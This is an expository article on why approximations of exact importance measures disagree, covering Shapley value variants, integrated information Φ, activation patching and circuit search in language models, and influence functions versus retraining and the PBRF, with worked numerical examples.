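# When approximations of exact importance measures disagree: Shapley values, integrated information and causal effects inside neural networks

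## What exact importance measures ask, and what they cost

An importance measure assigns a number to a part of a system according to how much that part matters to what the system does. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained AI models arrive at their outputs, use such measures to find which words of a prompt determined an answer, or which units inside the model produced it. Several of these measures have exact mathematical definitions, but computing them takes so many runs of the model that it is feasible only for small cases. Researchers therefore use substitutes that take less computation, and two substitutes for the same quantity often give different answers. The exactly defined quantity is called the target, and a procedure that approximates it from limited computation or data is called an estimator. Some substitutes have a known bound on their error, and those without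 one are called proxies.

### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. It passes a list of numbers through a series of layers and outputs one or more scores. The items in that list are the input features. They are entries such as age or account balance for a model that rates loan applicants, pixels or patches of pixels for an image model, and tokens (words or fragments of words) for a language model. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the scores are right often enough.

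Internal components are the parts of the calculation between the input and the output. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce a number called its activation. Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads as well as neurons. At each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones and brings in a weighted mix of the information stored there. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in total. A language model's last step produces a score for every possible next token, and researchers often take the difference between the scores of two candidate answers as the output to explain.

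Researchers can choose how finely to divide a model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat the model as a graph whose nodes can be whole layers or single neurons at single positions in the text. A finer division locates a behaviour more precisely but leaves more nodes to test.

### Altering one part and recomputing the rest

Given the prompt "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", a competent model continues with "Anna". If the second "Tom" becomes "Anna", the right continuation is "Tom". A researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then runs the first prompt again with the output of one attention head replaced by its stored value from the second prompt. This replacement is an intervention. If the scores now move towards "Tom", the head has a causal effect on the choice of name, and the size of the movement measures the effect. Every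 later layer recomputes from the replaced value, so the measured change includes the head's indirect effects through other components that read its output.

A component's activity can correlate with a model's output even when the component has no causal effect on it. For example, an attention head might be active whenever the right answer is "Anna" only because it receives the same information as the head that produces the answer. If no later layer uses the first head's output, overwriting that output changes nothing, so the head's causal effect is zero. The same can happen with input features. If two columns of a table match in every row and the model uses only the first, the second correlates perfectly with whatever the first contributes, but changing it doesn't affect the output.

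However, the intervention creates an input in which the two columns differ, and no such input occurred in the data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to choices of this kind, above all how to define a feature's absence. They also warn against reading a statement about a model as a statement about the world. For example, raising the income entry in a loan application shows how the model's score responds, but not whether a pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay.

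Integrated information, a measure of how far a system as a whole exceeds its parts, rests on the same idea. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018), the paper on the standard software for calculating it, describes setting a system into each of its possible states in turn and recording which state follows. Every starting state gets equal weight, so states the system visits often do not dominate the result. This procedure is rarely possible with living tissue. In *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, Onoda (2026) instead counted the transitions observed in recordings from mice and rats. Mayner and colleagues caution that a table of transitions built from recordings may not satisfy the calculation's assumptions.

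### Four targets

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how players in a cooperative game should divide a joint payoff. In interpretability, the players are input features and the payoff is the model's output. If features are added one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is added, taken over all possible orders. The set of features present at any point is called a coalition, and a value function assigns a payoff to each coalition. Many value functions fill in the absent features from a set of examples called the background data. How the value function handles absent features determines whether the result describes interventions on the model's input or associations in the data.

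Integrated information, written Φ, comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi and colleagues have developed through several versions. Φ is a single number for a whole system in a given state. To find it, one cuts connections between parts of the system, measures how much each cut reduces the system's power to constrain its own past and future, and looks for the cut that reduces it least. If some cut doesn't reduce it at all, the system is no more than its parts and Φ is zero. According to the theory, Φ is the amount of consciousness, though scientists dispute whether that claim is scientific. Φ is still useful for studying estimators because it has an exact definition but takes an extraordinary amount of computation.

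The effect of one component is the change in output when the activation of a single head or neuron is replaced with its activation from another prompt, as in the example of Anna and Tom. Researchers call this activation patching and usually average the result over many pairs of prompts. They can also use other replacement values, such as zero, and each defines a slightly different effect.

Finding the smallest sufficient set means testing components in groups, because a head can look unimportant when a researcher patches it alone and yet matter in combination with another. A set of components that researchers claim carries out a behaviour is called a circuit. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) overwrite the outputs of a whole set of heads with values from a donor prompt and count a success when the model then prefers the donor's answer. A set is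 sufficient if its success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 90%, and the target is the size of the smallest such set. On the task of naming the right person, GPT-2 small needs three heads at that threshold, while five models of the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, need two. All six are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate, so the difference does not show up in their accuracy.

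### The arithmetic of cost

An exact Shapley calculation needs the value of every coalition of features. With d features there are 2^d coalitions, since each feature is either present or absent. Among three datasets common in this literature, one on criminal defendants has seven features and therefore 128 coalitions, while a German credit dataset has twenty features and 1,048,576 coalitions. In the third, news sentences average about 44 words, and a sentence of that length has some 17.6 trillion coalitions. If the value function averages over 100 background examples, each coalition requires 100 model runs, so the credit dataset takes about 105 million runs for one applicant. Sarpong and Commey put the general limit of exact computation at about twenty features, but they describe an algorithm for models built from decision trees that uses the tree structure to avoid the enumeration.

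The computation needed for integrated information grows even faster. For version 3.0 of the theory and a system of n units that are each on or off, Mayner and colleagues say it grows as n·53^n. That expression is about 2.1 billion at n = 5 and about 1.7 × 10^18 at n = 10. The base is so large because each added unit multiplies the number of states, subsystems, groups of units within them and ways of cutting them.

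Actual running times on small systems grow more slowly than the formula's worst case. On 32 processor cores, Mayner and colleagues needed about one second for a ring of three units, 16 seconds for five and 2.75 hours for seven. Going from five units to seven multiplied the time by roughly 600, compared with about 3,900 under the formula. If adding two more units multiplied it by 600 again, a ring of nine would take more than two months. Times vary considerably with the wiring, and Mayner and colleagues put the practical limit at 10 to 12 units.

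Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) point out in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* that the calculation also requires complete knowledge of the system's transition probabilities. Ten binary units have 1,024 possible starting states, and thirty have more than a billion. Studies from 2026 used much smaller systems. Danilczuk, Pokropski and Suffczynski (2026), in *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, applied version 3.0 to three simulated neurons, and Onoda applied version 4.0 to systems of four elements, each a pool of real neurons.

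Activation patching takes comparatively little computation, because it needs only one extra run of the model per component per prompt. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) studies Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 1,152 attention heads. Patching every head on a hundred prompts takes 115,200 interventions, which is feasible. Neurons are far more numerous. One layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 of them, and patching each in turn took Zhang and colleagues between 53 and 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task. An estimate from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes, took about 0.3 seconds for the same layer.

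The count grows further if a neuron counts as a separate component at each position in the text. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens in DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes. At a thousand runs per second, measuring them all would take a month. Still, because the number of runs is proportional to the number of components measured, a researcher can always measure a few exactly and compare them with the estimates. This is harder with Shapley values, since even one exact value requires the whole enumeration.

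Searching over sets of components again requires enumeration, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have 2^144 subsets, about 2.2 × 10^43. But the computation needed to find the smallest sufficient set depends on that set's size. There are 144 single heads, 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 17 million sets of four. He and colleagues computed all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts and found a sufficient set of three. That search covered only the 14 candidates, but they also established that no single head or pair among all 144 suffices, so three is the minimum for the whole model.

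Enumeration quickly becomes impractical as circuits grow. In Pythia-160m, another model with 144 heads, the smallest set their search found for continuing a repeated pattern had twelve heads. Proving this way that no smaller set works would mean testing every set of up to eleven heads, about 10^16 sets, each on many prompts.

### Measuring disagreement

There are several ways to measure the difference between two methods' results for the same components, and they can lead to different conclusions. The following example uses invented numbers for the known effects of five attention heads and two estimates of those effects.

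| Head | Exact effect | Estimate P | Estimate Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| D | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the estimate and the exact value. It is 0.106 for P, which halves every effect, and 0.032 for Q. On this measure, Q is more than three times as accurate.

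*Rank correlation* compares the two orderings of the heads by magnitude. Spearman's coefficient is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. P keeps the exact order and scores 1, while Q swaps B and C and scores 0.9. If the heads were ordered by signed value instead, with negative effects at the bottom, Q would score 0.8, so a reported rank correlation is hard to interpret without knowing which ordering was used.

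*Overlap of the top k* is the share of the k largest items that two lists have in common. The exact top two are A and B. P has the same two, but Q has A and C, so its overlap is one half. With k = 3, Q's overlap is complete, although B and C are in the wrong order.

Q gets one of the five signs wrong, giving head D a positive effect when its exact effect is negative. The error is small, but it would lead a reader to think that D supports an answer it actually opposes.

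P is the better estimate for deciding which heads to study first, and Q is better for finding out how much each head contributes. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) based the measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* on interviews with 25 data scientists, who cared about the top features, their order and their signs. All but one said that raw sizes from different methods are not comparable. Their reason was that two popular methods use different scales: LIME reports the coefficients of a simple linear model fitted around a single input, whereas SHAP reports estimated Shapley values.

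That objection no longer holds when both columns estimate the same target in the same units, and ignoring size then hides real errors. Any rank correlation would give P a perfect score even though every value in it is wrong by half. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) adds Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared gaps, to the usual measures of disagreement. This distance is 0.33 for P and 0.11 for Q. For estimators that should track Φ closely, Nilsen and colleagues report the slope of a fitted line alongside the correlation, and the slope reveals a constant factor.

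The measures also disagree on real models. In one of the settings that Zhang and colleagues tested on Qwen3-8B, a method for selecting heads for exact measurement lowered the mean absolute error by 11%, but the share of the ten most important heads that it recovered fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

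## Approximation, proxy and change of target

A rank correlation or a mean error measures how far two sets of scores differ, but not why. More computation will bring the scores together if both methods estimate the same quantity from too few samples, but not if they estimate different quantities.

### What counts as an approximation

Researchers have often described measures computed from brain recordings as approximations of Φ. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, consider this a misuse of the word. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

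1. A quantity A approximates a quantity B only if both are well defined and one can determine a bound on the largest possible gap between them.
2. Φ has no defined value for a human brain, because its formula needs the probabilities of the next state given the present state alone, and a brain's next state also depends on its earlier history.
3. Therefore no number computed from brain recordings approximates Φ. The numbers in use are proxies.

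Newton's theory of gravitation approximates the path that Einstein's theory predicts for a rocket, because both theories define a path and physicists can calculate how far apart the paths can get. Gross domestic product, by contrast, is a proxy for a country's standard of living. It gives some information about living standards, but no formula connects it to any index of well-being, even in theory.

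Their third example is transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one signal helps to predict another. Estimates from a finite recording converge to the true transfer entropy between the two signals as the recording gets longer, provided the signals' statistics stay the same over time. If the signals are voltages from two electrodes on the scalp, the same estimate is only a proxy for the flow of information between the regions of cortex underneath. Anyone who calls an estimate accurate therefore has to say which quantity it is meant to estimate.

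The conclusion follows from the premises. For brains, the second premise is enough by itself, because the error of an approximation is undefined when the quantity being approximated is undefined. Requiring a bound on the error matters more for quantities that are defined, such as Shapley values, but it is less clear how strict that bound should be.

### Three borderline cases

Random sampling rarely comes with a useful bound on the largest possible error. For example, if a model outputs a probability, one can estimate a feature's Shapley value by averaging its contribution over randomly drawn orders of the features. Each contribution lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, about 3,000 orders bring the estimate within 0.05 of the exact value with a probability of at least 95%, but an unlucky draw could still miss by far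 more.

Taken literally, the definition excludes this estimator. But it would also exclude the transfer entropy example, where Barrett and colleagues rely on convergence with infinite data and state no bound for a finite recording. It seems more sensible to accept a bound that holds with a stated probability. Proven convergence is a weaker guarantee, because it shows that the error eventually vanishes but not how large it is now.

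A first-order expansion replaces a curve with its tangent. If the curve's second derivative is at most M in absolute value over a step of length h, the error is at most Mh²/2. With M = 2, a step of 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.01, while a step of 3 could give an error of 9. The expansion counts as an approximation only over steps for which someone can establish M. Replacing an activation inside a neural network is often a large step with an unknown M, so gradient estimates of the replacement's effect are proxies until someone measures their error.

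Barrett and colleagues use a looser standard than this when they call Granger causality an approximation to transfer entropy. Granger causality fits a linear model, so in a nonlinear system more data improves its estimate of only the linear part of the dependence. Without a bound on what the linear model leaves out, Granger causality is a proxy by their own definition.

Strong correlation in small cases is also not enough to show that a proxy approximates the exact measure. Correlation ignores constant factors, such as the halving of every effect in the previous section's example, and it covers only the systems that someone has tested. Barrett and colleagues mention small systems of logic gates in which a practical measure of brain complexity is related to an earlier version of Φ, but point out that nobody can extend the link to a realistic model of a whole brain, where Φ is undefined. Such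 a correlation is a good reason to use a proxy and may be the only evidence available, but it is evidence of approximation only when there is also an argument for why the relation should persist in larger systems.

### Four causes of disagreement

Sampling error is the difference between runs that draw different random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses an applicant a loan. In one run of a Shapley estimator, the top three features are credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In a second run, with the same model and applicant, they are savings, checking account status and credit history. The estimator filled in absent features from 100 randomly drawn background examples, and a larger draw would bring the runs closer together.

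Systematic error shifts the result of every run in the same direction. Someone who estimates the area under a curve with ten rectangles gets the same wrong answer each time, and can reduce the error only by using narrower rectangles.

Two methods can also have different targets. Hwang and colleagues summarised the background data with K-means, which replaces many examples with a few cluster centres. The runs then agreed more closely, but the results could be far from those computed with the full training data. The background data are part of the value function, so using the cluster centres defines a different Shapley value. Someone who judged the methods only by their stability would mistake this change of target for an improvement.

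Finally, the target may be undefined, as Φ is for brains, or not unique. Neural network training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data produce different models. The effect of removing a training example therefore has no single value until someone specifies which run, or which average over runs, they mean.

### With unlimited computation

A thought experiment helps to tell these causes apart: with unlimited computation, would the methods converge, and would they converge to the same value?

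If two methods would converge to the same value with unlimited computation, their disagreement is numerical error, and a researcher can reduce it by drawing more samples or choosing a more efficient estimator. If they would converge to different values, more computation only makes the difference clearer. Each method may estimate its own target correctly, so the choice depends on what the researcher wants to know, and averaging the two results generally estimates neither target. If a method would not converge, or its limit would depend on an arbitrary setting such as a random seed, the researcher needs to finish defining the target before anyone can judge an estimator of it.

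The test of whether extra computation closes the gap between a method and its target is ambiguous until one says what that computation may change. Computing a gradient to more decimal places only gives a more precise gradient. The remaining gap is systematic error if the method belongs to a series of finer versions that approach the target, for instance by adding second-order and third-order terms. If the gap closes only when someone rewrites the definition, the method has a different target.

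A researcher can run part of the experiment by repeatedly quadrupling the number of samples, which roughly halves the sampling error each time. A gap that levels off above zero has another cause. To tell whether that cause is systematic error or a difference in targets, the researcher has to work out what each procedure computes in the limit.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one example were left out of its training data. They come from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into machine learning in 2017. The target is usually leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without the example and comparing the two models. Doing this for every example takes one training run per example.

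Write L(z, θ) for the loss, the model's error on example z when its weights are θ, and J(θ) for the average loss over all N training examples. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise J. Now subtract ε·L(z, θ) from J and minimise again. At ε = 0 nothing has changed, and at ε = 1/N the example no longer contributes. The gradient is zero at every minimum, and differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives the rate at which the weights move at the start:

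dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how J curves in each direction. The influence function assumes that the weights keep moving at this initial rate until ε reaches 1/N. The predicted change in the loss on a test example is then

(1/N) ∇L(z_test, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The same H serves for every training example, so the method needs no retraining.

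Suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − x)². The best fit is the mean, 4, and H is 1. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it changes θ by −6/5, or −1.2. The actual change is −1.5, because the mean of the other four numbers is 2.5. The formula underestimates the change because J becomes flatter as the example's weight falls to zero, and the minimum moves faster than it did at the start. A Newton step, which recalculates H without the removed example, gives exactly 2.5 here.

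This error is systematic, and in this example it shrinks as the dataset grows. It also occurs for groups: if one removes both 10 and 1, the formula adds −1.2 and +0.6 to predict a change of −0.6, but the true change is −1. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) traces the formula's additivity to the first-order expansion and notes that the true effect of removing a group is not additive.

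*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows how large such errors get for convex models, whose loss has no separate valleys. Earlier proofs assumed strong curvature over the whole range of possible weights. The new proof assumes it only near the Newton step, which can be computed without retraining. For logistic regression with n examples, d normally distributed features and k examples removed at random, where k and d are far below √n, the Newton step's average error is of order kd/n², up to logarithmic factors. When d is much larger than k, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of roughly √(d/k), or about ten for one removed example and 100 features. In this setting the influence function meets the definition of an approximation, although its error bound is only local.

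### What influence functions track in neural networks

The derivation fails for neural networks. Their loss can have many flat-bottomed minima, and training usually stops before reaching one, so H may have no inverse. Practitioners therefore replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the network itself and has no negative eigenvalues. They add a constant λ, called damping, to its diagonal to make it invertible. They evaluate everything at the weights θs where training stopped and solve the resulting equations with an iterative procedure that they stop before it converges.

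The results often match retraining poorly, and in 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues concluded that influence functions in deep learning are fragile. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, instead split the mismatch into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because the formula follows a minimum outwards from the trained weights, whereas retraining normally begins from the initial weights and may end up in a different valley.
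- The proximity gap comes from damping, which is mathematically the same as a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
- The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early. Further training without the example also improves the fit to all the other examples, which has nothing to do with the removal.
- Linearisation error comes from extending the initial rate of change in a straight line.
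- Solver error comes from cutting the iterative procedure short.

They reserve the word "error" for linearisation and the solver, because each of the three gaps changes the quantity under study. Together the gaps lead to a new target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It consists of the weights θ that minimise

(1/N) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θs, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θs‖²

where f(θ, x) is the network's prediction for input x. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new prediction has moved from the old one on a scale set by the loss. For squared error it is proportional to the squared distance. The first term holds the predictions on the training data in place, the second pushes up the loss on the chosen example, and the third holds the weights in place. The PBRF thus describes a trained network that gets worse on one example while changing as little as possible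 otherwise.

To compare the targets, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples one at a time and measured the change in loss on test data. The table gives the linear (Pearson) correlation between the influence estimates and each of three reference values, for networks that classify handwritten digits. "MLP" is a plain network with two hidden layers, and the others are image networks of increasing complexity.

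| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Correlations over so few deletions are noisy, and the rank correlation with the PBRF is only 0.52 for LeNet. Still, the difference between the last column and the other two is too large and too regular to be chance. Logistic regression models, whose loss has a single minimum, showed little mismatch of any kind. Someone who tested influence functions only on such models would expect them to predict retraining in neural networks too.

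Unlimited computation would eliminate the solver error, but the estimates would still not approach the results of retraining. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss–Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF, no longer as an approximation to the classical quantity. The formula gives the PBRF's exact initial rate of change, but linearisation error remains for any removal of finite size.

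An engineer who raises the damping strength λ to stabilise the calculation also changes what it estimates, because each value of λ defines its own PBRF. Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduced both the solver error and the linearisation error but widened the proximity gap.

Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as the standard for judging influence functions, since it serves many of the same purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the PBRF as its target, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges estimates of group influence against it instead of against retraining. This is reasonable when the aim is to find examples worth inspecting, but it doesn't show someone who asks a company to delete their data how a model trained without that data would behave.

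### Work since 2025

Some of the mismatch may come from randomness in the retraining. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat the outcome of training as a probability distribution over models. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts this distribution very slightly, while a single retraining run is one random draw from it. On their account, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", and a low correlation with single runs doesn't show that a method is wrong about the distribution. This is compatible with Bae and colleagues' findings, because a comparison of single runs counts some random variation as part of the warm-start gap.

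Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that influence functions can arise without a convex loss. They start from unrolled differentiation, which calculates how the final parameters respond to the weight given to a training example by differentiating through every step of training. If training converges to a local minimum and several technical conditions hold, this response converges to the influence function plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat. In a small regression task, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. The theorem assumes long training with shrinking steps, so it offers less support for a network whose training stopped early.

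Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed the randomness from the target by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data, so that retraining without a given set of examples has exactly one outcome. They then differentiated through the whole training run. For an image classifier with a random 1% of its training data removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

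The method is still a first-order expansion, and its accuracy falls when 20% of the data are removed. For small removals, earlier methods evidently failed mainly because they calculated the derivative inaccurately or calculated the derivative of something else, not because they used a first-order expansion. The training procedure must respond smoothly to changes in the data, so it sometimes has to be modified, and each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation for large sets of test examples by differentiating weighted combinations of them and estimating the individual results.

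Removing an example can also change the data that come later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers systems whose behaviour affects the data they will learn from. For these systems, the definition of the target has to specify whether the later data stay fixed.

Systematic error also remains. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on images of digits and found that more accurate curvature matrices consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the loss in score quality came from K-FAC, a common shortcut that treats a layer's inputs and its gradients as independent and so misjudges how strongly the training loss curves in each direction. Large models need such shortcuts. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradients enough to compute influence scores for a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8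 million training examples. They compared their scores with retrained models on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and used a different measure of quality for the largest model.

Many users want to know whether the high-scoring examples include those the model learned from. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They selected test cases that only the model trained on the full data got right, and checked what share of the ten sentences scored as most influential came from the removed set. The share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself" it was 30%, although a simple keyword search found the removed sentences perfectly. For facts it was at most 35%.

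The scores could still be right when the share is low, because models may learn a fact partly from sentences that mention only one of the two things it connects. Such sentences made up 66% of the most influential ones for a model trained on Wikipedia. Whether a sentence contains the fact is a third standard, alongside retraining and the PBRF, and a method could do well on one and badly on another.

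Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled every gradient to the same length, so that a few examples with very large gradients would not dominate the ranking. This made single mentions count for more in very short texts, and fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." rose to the top. The scaled score no longer estimates the size of an example's effect, so the scaling changed the target again.

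## Shapley values: one formula, several targets

A single formula defines Shapley values, but it needs a value function as input, and researchers use several. Their targets can therefore differ before they estimate anything.

### The formula and its axioms

Write N for the set of all d features and v(S) for the payoff of a coalition S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

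The second bracket is feature i's marginal contribution, the change in payoff when i joins S. The first bracket is the weight, the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order of all d features. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways before i, and the remaining features in (d − |S| − 1)! ways after it, out of d! orders in total. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two.

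The usual argument for this formula is that no other rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the payoff of all features together minus the payoff of none.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes any coalition's payoff gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game's payoffs are the sum of two others', so are its values.

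*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives the full proof. It starts with simple games, in each of which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of some set T, and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom assigns zero to every feature outside T, and symmetry and efficiency split the payoff equally among the members of T. Every other game is a weighted sum of these, so linearity determines its values too.

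In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular for explaining models. They claimed that a shorter list of axioms, without symmetry, was enough to single out Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, refute this with a rule that always adds the features in the same order. The rule satisfies the shorter list, but the credit it gives each feature can depend on that order. For example, if a model multiplies three features that are nearly always 0, and all three happen to be 1, the feature added last gets almost all the credit.

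*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a later version of the theorem that includes a symmetry condition. It also assumes a function that maps each coalition to an input for the model. That assumption matters more than the missing axiom, because a trained model accepts only complete inputs and has no payoff for a coalition until someone decides how to handle the absent features. The axioms determine a unique set of values only after someone has chosen v.

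### Three ways to leave a feature out

Let f be the model, x the input to explain, and x_S the values of the features in S. Three value functions are common:

- The baseline version, v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest), takes the absent features from a fixed reference input b, such as all zeros or an average applicant.
- The interventional version, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], takes them from randomly drawn examples, regardless of the values of the present features, and averages the outputs.
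- The conditional version, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], averages only over examples that share the present features' values.

Interventional values are the average of baseline values over randomly drawn baselines. They equal conditional values when the features are independent, but generally not otherwise.

The smallest example of the difference has two features. The first, x₁, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second, x₂, always equals x₁. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

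| Coalition | Interventional payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The payoffs differ only in the third row, where only x₂ = 1 is present. The interventional version draws x₁ independently of x₂, which gives an average output of 0.5. In the conditional version, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the average output is 1. Averaging over the two possible orders gives interventional values of 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and conditional values of 0.25 for each. Both pairs add up to 0.5, as efficiency requires. All of these values are exact, so more computation would not reduce the difference between the two versions.

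Baseline Shapley values depend on the reference input. They are 1 and 0 when the reference input is (0, 0), and both are 0 when it is (1, 1).

Less visible choices also change the target. When several features are absent, a researcher can take all their values from a single example or draw each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice changes the totals when the model is the product x₁x₂ of the same copied features. At (1, 1), each feature gets 0.25 with values from a single example and 0.375 with separate draws.

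Defining the value function also means choosing which model output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared explanations of a single model's probability, its log-odds and its final accept-or-reject decision. The explanations differed in the signs of some features' attributions and in which feature mattered most.

### Fidelity to the model or to the data

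In the copied-feature example, the interventional values correctly show that the model doesn't use x₂. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that people who invoke the dummy axiom expect this result. Conditional values satisfy the axiom for v, but v depends on the data as well as the model, so a feature that f ignores can still change v.

A linear model trained to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features used only three of them. The conditional Shapley values of the other seven were non-zero, while their baseline Shapley values were zero. Someone auditing a lender for discrimination could therefore conclude from conditional values that a model uses a forbidden feature when it doesn't.

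Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of causality. They argue that dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input, so the remaining features should not be used to infer its value. The SHAP paper defined its target with conditional expectations and approximated them with unconditional ones, which Janzing and colleagues consider the right target. In their view, later attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately moved it further from what it should measure.

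Interventional values depend on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur, which is the argument for using conditional values instead. For example, if x₂ is again a copy of x₁, the models f = x₁ and g = 11x₁ − 10x₂ agree on every possible input. At (1, 1), however, the interventional values are 0.5 and 0 for f, but 5.5 and −5 for g. The conditional values are 0.25 and 0.25 for both. Training does little to constrain a model's output on impossible inputs, so large interventional values can reflect behaviour that no user will encounter. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites earlier work that raises the same concern about highly correlated features.

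Conditional values are harder to estimate, because few examples share the exact values of several features. If every value in an applicant's record is unique in the data, the only match for any non-empty coalition is the applicant. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same value, whatever the model computes. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting examples as matches if their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. The two settings gave different attributions, with no clear reason to prefer either.

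"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" favours a fixed baseline and proves, from axioms about f itself, that the resulting method is unique. The proof needs two further axioms: changing a feature's units must not change the attributions, and raising a feature must not lower its attribution if the model never decreases in that feature. Replacing the second with a proportionality axiom gives a different unique method, Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³, a baseline of zero and the input (5, 1), the baseline Shapley values are 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. The attributions also depend on which baseline is chosen. If the baseline includes a rejected applicant's own age, age gets zero attribution, which may be useful to an applicant who wants to know what they can change.

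*Causal Shapley Values* proposes another value function, which sets the present features by intervention and lets the change spread to whatever they cause in the world. For the copied features, the result depends on which one is the original. If x₂ causes x₁, each gets 0.25, but if x₁ causes x₂, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. The data are identical in both cases, so the causal direction has to be known from another source.

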